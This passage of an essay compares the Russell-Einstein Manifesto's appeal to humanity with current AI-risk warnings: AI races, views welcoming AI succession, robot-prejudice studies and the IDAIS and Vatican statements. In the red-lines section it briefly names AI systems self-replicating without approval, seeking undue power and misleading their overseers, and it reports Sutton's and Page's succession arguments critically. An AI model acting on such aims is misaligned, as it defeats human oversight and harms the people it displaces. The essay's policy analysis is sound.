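They also worry that a war could start before anybody finishes. If China feared that American AI would soon be able to find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or intercept every missile, Chinese leaders might fire their missiles in a crisis while they still could. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods, even if a superintelligence devised them. Even if he is right, frightened leaders may be quick to fire. AI is also harder to count than planes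 or missiles, so each side may misjudge the other's strength and both may enter a war expecting to win.

The argument about war is close to Russell's. The rivals still have nuclear weapons, and a country that provokes a nuclear war by getting ahead in AI gains nothing. The argument about control depends on whether engineers can learn to control superintelligence, which is still an open technical question. If they can, the first country to do so could gain a great deal at everyone else's expense. Russell could point to the fallout from the Bravo test, which scientists had measured on the Lucky Dragon, but nobody can run a comparable test of losing control of a superintelligence.

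It seems that nobody can win a race to build an AI that nobody can control, but governments disagree about whether the race will produce such an AI. A government that thinks the risk is small has a reason to race, as in the two-developer model.

Even governments that see the danger may not trust each other to act on it. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the reporter Meaghan Tobin that the United States and China each worry that if they slow down for safety, the other will "zoom ahead". Some analysts expect spies to steal whatever made such a lead possible, so it might not last. Such theft would weaken the case for racing, but it would also stop a careful country from keeping a dangerous design to itself.

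### People who would accept AI successors

The Manifesto describes humanity as a species "whose disappearance none of us can desire". That was a safe assumption about nuclear war, which would have left nothing in humanity's place. An AI that replaced humanity would still exist afterward, and a few prominent people in the field think such a replacement could be a good outcome.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist in Canada, is the best known of them. He shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error. In "AI Succession", a talk he recorded for a 2023 conference in Shanghai, Sutton argued that people should prepare for the succession from humanity to AI but not fear it. He gave four reasons for thinking it inevitable in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

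1. No government or organization speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that power will pass to AI or to AI-enhanced people. He thought people could choose to see the AIs as their offspring and take pride in them.

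The four reasons are about what will happen, and someone could accept all of them and still be horrified. Sutton bases his case for taking pride on a comparison with offspring. Parents usually hope that their children will outlive them, but they don't expect their children to displace them while they are still alive. The first reason also describes the situation that Russell was trying to change. If the main governments could agree to stop short of superintelligence, as they have sometimes agreed to limit nuclear weapons, succession would no longer be inevitable.

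The other famous example is second-hand. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalls an argument at a party between Larry Page, a founder of Google, and Elon Musk. Page argued that digital life is a natural and desirable next step in evolution. When Musk objected, Page called him "speciesist", meaning that he treated some forms of life as inferior only because they were made of silicon. Musk has told the story too, but he was Page's opponent in the argument and later competed with Google. Page may have been joking, or may have changed his mind since.

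The charge has some force, because if an AI could suffer and form attachments, it would be hard to justify mistreating it merely because of what it was made of. But it doesn't follow that people should let AI replace them. People can respect an elephant's interests and still defend themselves against it. Most of the 8 billion people whom AI might replace have also had no say in whether that happens.

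Bostrom raised a different problem in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined a future with astonishing technology but no conscious beings, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. A successor might be better than people at every task yet experience nothing, in which case nobody would enjoy what it achieved. Those who welcome succession would need good evidence that this won't happen, and no one currently knows how to test an AI for consciousness.

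In *Magnifica humanitas* (2026), his first encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching), Pope Leo XIV wrote that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed". He distinguished transhumanism, which aims to enhance people through technology, from posthumanism, whose more radical forms look forward to humanity surpassing itself in a new evolutionary stage. He warned that if people come to see the human being as something to be perfected or surpassed, they will find it easier to treat some lives as less useful or less worthy, and to ask the most vulnerable to make "necessary sacrifices".

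The warning about vulnerable people is a prediction, and it may not apply to everyone Leo criticizes. Someone can think AIs might one day matter morally and also fight for the rights of disabled people. Leo's deeper reason is religious. He believes people can become "more than human" through God's grace rather than technology. Readers who don't share his faith have to rely on the prediction or find their own reasons.

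The idea that AI might succeed humanity is more of a problem for the theory behind priority framing than for Russell. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk refers to intelligent life originating on Earth, which could include AI. And if extinction is so bad mainly because 100 billion future people would never exist, then 100 billion happy AIs might make up for much of the loss. Russell's argument from self-interest avoids this problem, because an impressive successor makes no difference to a reader who is about to die.

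Hardly anyone wants AI to kill people, and a supporter of peaceful succession could join a campaign against a violent one, so Russell's second premise still holds in a narrower form. But the exceptions have more influence now than they would have had in 1955, when a few readers who didn't mind extinction could not have done much about it. Page helped found one of the leading AI companies, and companies use Sutton's research to train their models.

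### The machine as the outsider

Russell and Einstein asked whether people would choose death "because we cannot forget our quarrels". This made sense because hydrogen bombs are mostly dangerous to people who have enemies. If the United States and the Soviet Union had become friends, the bombs could have stayed in storage. Friendship between the United States and China would make AI safer too, since neither would need to hurry. Forgetting quarrels may be necessary for dealing with AI, but it isn't enough, because a peaceful, united world could still build a superintelligence and lose control of it.

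On the other hand, AI gives people an outsider, which the bomb did not. Schmitt had objected that humanity has no enemy, at least not on this planet, but a hostile AI would be one. *Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced* (Jackson, Gray and Castelo, 2020) compares the possible effect of robots to the film *Independence Day*, in which the people of Earth unite against an alien attack.

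*Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020), by the same three researchers, describes six studies that tested the idea with about 3,000 participants in total. The researchers expected differences between people to seem smaller once people had robots to compare themselves with.

| Study | Participants | How robots came up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
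| 1 | 181 | Participants said how anxious robots made them | Those more anxious about robots were less prejudiced (correlations of −0.16 to −0.25) |
| 2 | 323 | An article said that robots were taking jobs, or that this was largely a myth | Those who read about robots taking jobs rejected fewer of four groups as neighbors (0.38 rather than 0.59 on average) |
| 3 | 599 | Half rated a humanoid robot, as well as human groups, for roles such as doctor or a child's spouse | They rated the human groups 7.7 points higher on a 100-point scale |
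| 4 | 729 | Half had robots in an imaginary community where they gave out bonuses | The gap between White and Black workers' bonuses was $1.29 instead of $4.67 |
| 5 | 583 | Participants wrote about robot workers, an anxious moment or their breakfast | Those who wrote about robots identified with one more group, but were no less prejudiced |
| 6 | 607 | Half read that robots might soon be marrying people and running for office | They felt closer to humanity and rated other groups 5.2 points higher |

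The effects were small, averaging about a quarter of a standard deviation across the studies. In Study 2, two of the three results barely reached statistical significance and the third did not. In Study 4, the average bonus was $100, so even without robots the gap was under 5%. Robots had no significant effect on the smaller gap between White and Asian workers. Study 6 included many Black and Hispanic participants, and the effects were similar for them and for White participants.

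Some of the results also have simpler explanations. For part of Study 1, the researchers subtracted each person's average answer from all of that person's answers. This tends to produce negative correlations by itself, because if one answer is above a person's average, others have to be below it. In Study 3, someone who has just considered a robot as a son-in-law may move the slider up for any human without feeling much solidarity. In Study 6, the researchers asked participants to consider how they might feel about other humans if robots became more common, which nearly told them the hypothesis.

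Study 5 was the clearest failure, since writing about robots didn't change prejudice overall. It did lead people to put about one more of the twelve groups in the same box as themselves, and people who included more groups were less prejudiced. Jackson and colleagues concluded that robots reduced prejudice indirectly, through a sense of common humanity. But if that were the main effect, prejudice should have fallen overall. They suggest that the sorting task may have distracted people from the robots or that the result was a fluke. Either is possible, since Study 6 did find an overall effect.

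Data from outside the laboratory suggest the opposite. Jackson and colleagues compared 37 countries over 42 years and found that explicit prejudice rose more where automation was fastest, partly because of unemployment. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears* likewise describes how competition for jobs strains relations between native-born workers and immigrants. Vice's *No, Robots Aren't Going to Save Us From Racism* objects that fighting racism isn't that simple.

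Jackson and colleagues think the difference may depend on how people picture the technology. Humanoid robots in a factory can look like a rival group, which makes other people seem more alike. A self-checkout counter is just a machine, and a cashier who loses her job to one may blame immigrants. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals and analyzed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, and found AI described as anything from an ordinary software tool to a humanlike coworker or companion. So a warning about AI might bring people together if they think of it as humanlike, but not if they think of it as software.

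None of the six studies asked Americans about the Chinese government or any other potential rival. The results could differ when countries compete, because each side can treat the other's AI as the outsider and its own as a loyal servant. Americans who fear Chinese AI may then want to build their own faster.

Treating AI as the enemy also makes it easy to forget who built it. Anthis and colleagues cite Johnson and Verdicchio's earlier argument that people debating AI risk can mistake human autonomy for machine autonomy. A company that trains and releases a dangerous model has made a series of decisions, but talk of humanity against AI puts the company's managers on the same side as the people they endanger.

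### What "humanity" means

"Remember your humanity" can mean remembering that one belongs to the human species, or remembering to be humane. The Manifesto can use both senses, since a nuclear war would be a disaster in both. In warnings about AI, "humanity" can refer to the species that might die, the dignity of each person, or human beings as the ones in control. Some possible futures would be bad in one of these senses but not another.

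| What happens | Does the species survive? | Do people keep their dignity? | Are people in control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | No | No | No |
| AI runs the world kindly and people live in comfort | Yes | Disputed | No |
| A dictator uses obedient AI to watch and punish everyone else | Yes | No | Yes, but only the dictator |
| People choose to have no more children and leave the world to AI | No | Disputed | At first |

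The 2023 statement is about the second column. Someone who cares only about preventing extinction would not object to the dictator, and someone who cares only about keeping humans in control might not object either, although most people would find that future appalling.

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also begins with humanity as a whole, warning of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". It came from a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China and the West. The statement recalls that scientists and governments worked together in the depths of the Cold War to help avert a thermonuclear catastrophe. It then says that "Humanity again needs to coordinate", which presents humanity as having to act as well as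 being in danger.

The comparison with the Cold War is fair up to a point. Coordination such as the 1963 test ban helped avert nuclear war, but deterrence and luck probably helped too. The comparison also serves a different purpose from the Manifesto, which asked people to change how they thought because Russell had no record of success to point to in 1955. The scientists in Beijing could point to rivals who had already coordinated once in a similar situation without having to forget their quarrels.

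Their proposals are mostly about control. They wanted no AI system to be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, seek undue power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers and regulators about these abilities. To enforce these red lines, they proposed giving countries access to global markets only if an international audit found that their regulations met a common standard. This gives governments a selfish reason to comply, which seems wiser than relying on their concern for humanity. They also asked AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

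Prominent scientists from both sides took part in the meeting, which Russell's search for signatures had not achieved. The organizers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), names Bengio and Hinton along with Andrew Yao, another Turing Award winner, and the founding and current chairmen of the Beijing Academy of AI. On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to the organizers. The meeting was much more like Pugwash than like the press conference at Caxton Hall. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* likens the dialogues to the conferences that won the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, and Bengio made a similar comparison to Tobin, citing talks between American and Soviet scientists.

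Another group of experts gave more weight to dignity. In September 2025 the Vatican sponsored a World Meeting on Human Fraternity that included a roundtable on AI, according to Religion News Service's *Pope Leo urges ‘covenant of humanity’* (2025). On 12 September, an independent roundtable of experts from many countries and faiths issued *Fraternity in the age of AI* (2025) in Rome. They addressed the pope, all global leaders and "all People of Good Will", and hoped that people would come together "across nations, cultures, and creeds". Their wording is very close to that of 1955, but they never mentioned extinction. They wrote that AI must not threaten or diminish human life and dignity, or make humanity "redundant, disenfranchised, devalued or replaceable".

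An appeal to dignity covers harms that have already happened, including surveillance and the treatment of the workers who prepare data for AI. This makes it easier to accept for critics like Ng, who doubted that AI could cause extinction. But the roundtable also listed eleven principles, so readers have more to disagree with than in the 2023 statement.

Two of those principles concern control of AI. The roundtable opposed developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and clear public consent. It also wrote that AI systems must remain legal objects and cannot have "rights". The experts in Rome had to say who was outside humanity, which Russell never had to do because nobody was proposing rights for nuclear weapons. If an AI could one day suffer, a permanent ban on rights would be open to Page's charge of speciesism.

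In *Magnifica humanitas*, Leo asks what it means "to safeguard our humanity". He locates its essence in "the capacity for relationship and love", which people learn through acts such as reading to a child or keeping an elderly person company. A species that became very efficient and stopped doing these things would survive, but in Leo's sense it would have lost its humanity. The threat comes from people who treat efficiency as the measure of everything, a temptation that AI strengthens. Like Russell, Leo asks readers to change themselves first. He also praises institutions that put shared ideals into practice, such as the Red Cross and the United Nations.

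Leo made the link to weapons when he presented the encyclical on 25 May 2026. According to OSV News' *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (2026), he said that AI "needs to be disarmed", partly because people in the industry had warned him of autonomous weapons beyond effective human governance. In October he called on the church and artists to work together "to safeguard our humanity", according to Scribner's *Pope Leo says AI lacks the "spark of humanity"* (2026). Defining humanity by what machines lack is risky. As AI gets better at painting or comforting people, some readers will decide that nothing special is left to protect, whereas the case against killing everyone doesn't weaken as machines improve.

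Leo discussed control and responsibility when he spoke to AI researchers at a meeting of the Pontifical Academy for Life on 30 October 2026. InfoVaticana's *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) quotes him as saying that machines are instruments, not persons, and reports that he warned against giving them rights or legal personhood. AFP's *ローマ教皇、AIに法的人格や権利を与えるべきではないと主張「機械は人間ではない」* (2026) adds that he wanted the people who develop AI agents to bear clear responsibility for what the agents do. He said the "most urgent" challenge was to identify international institutions that could put ethical principles into practice, according to the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026).

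Leo's view of machines as instruments doesn't fit well with the hope that AI will unite people as an alien invasion might, because people don't form alliances against instruments. The effect that Jackson and colleagues were looking for depends on people seeing AI as a rival group, but seeing it as something developers made and sold helps to hold those developers responsible. The second view seems more useful, because a court or a government can take action against a developer. It may become harder to maintain if AI systems often act against their developers' wishes, though the owner of a dangerous dog is usually responsible for it even when it disobeys.

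Human control is probably the easiest of the three meanings for governments to accept, since no government wants to lose control of its own AI. But each will tend to imagine its own people in control. An American general and a Chinese general can both sincerely agree that AI must stay under human control and still race each other for that control.
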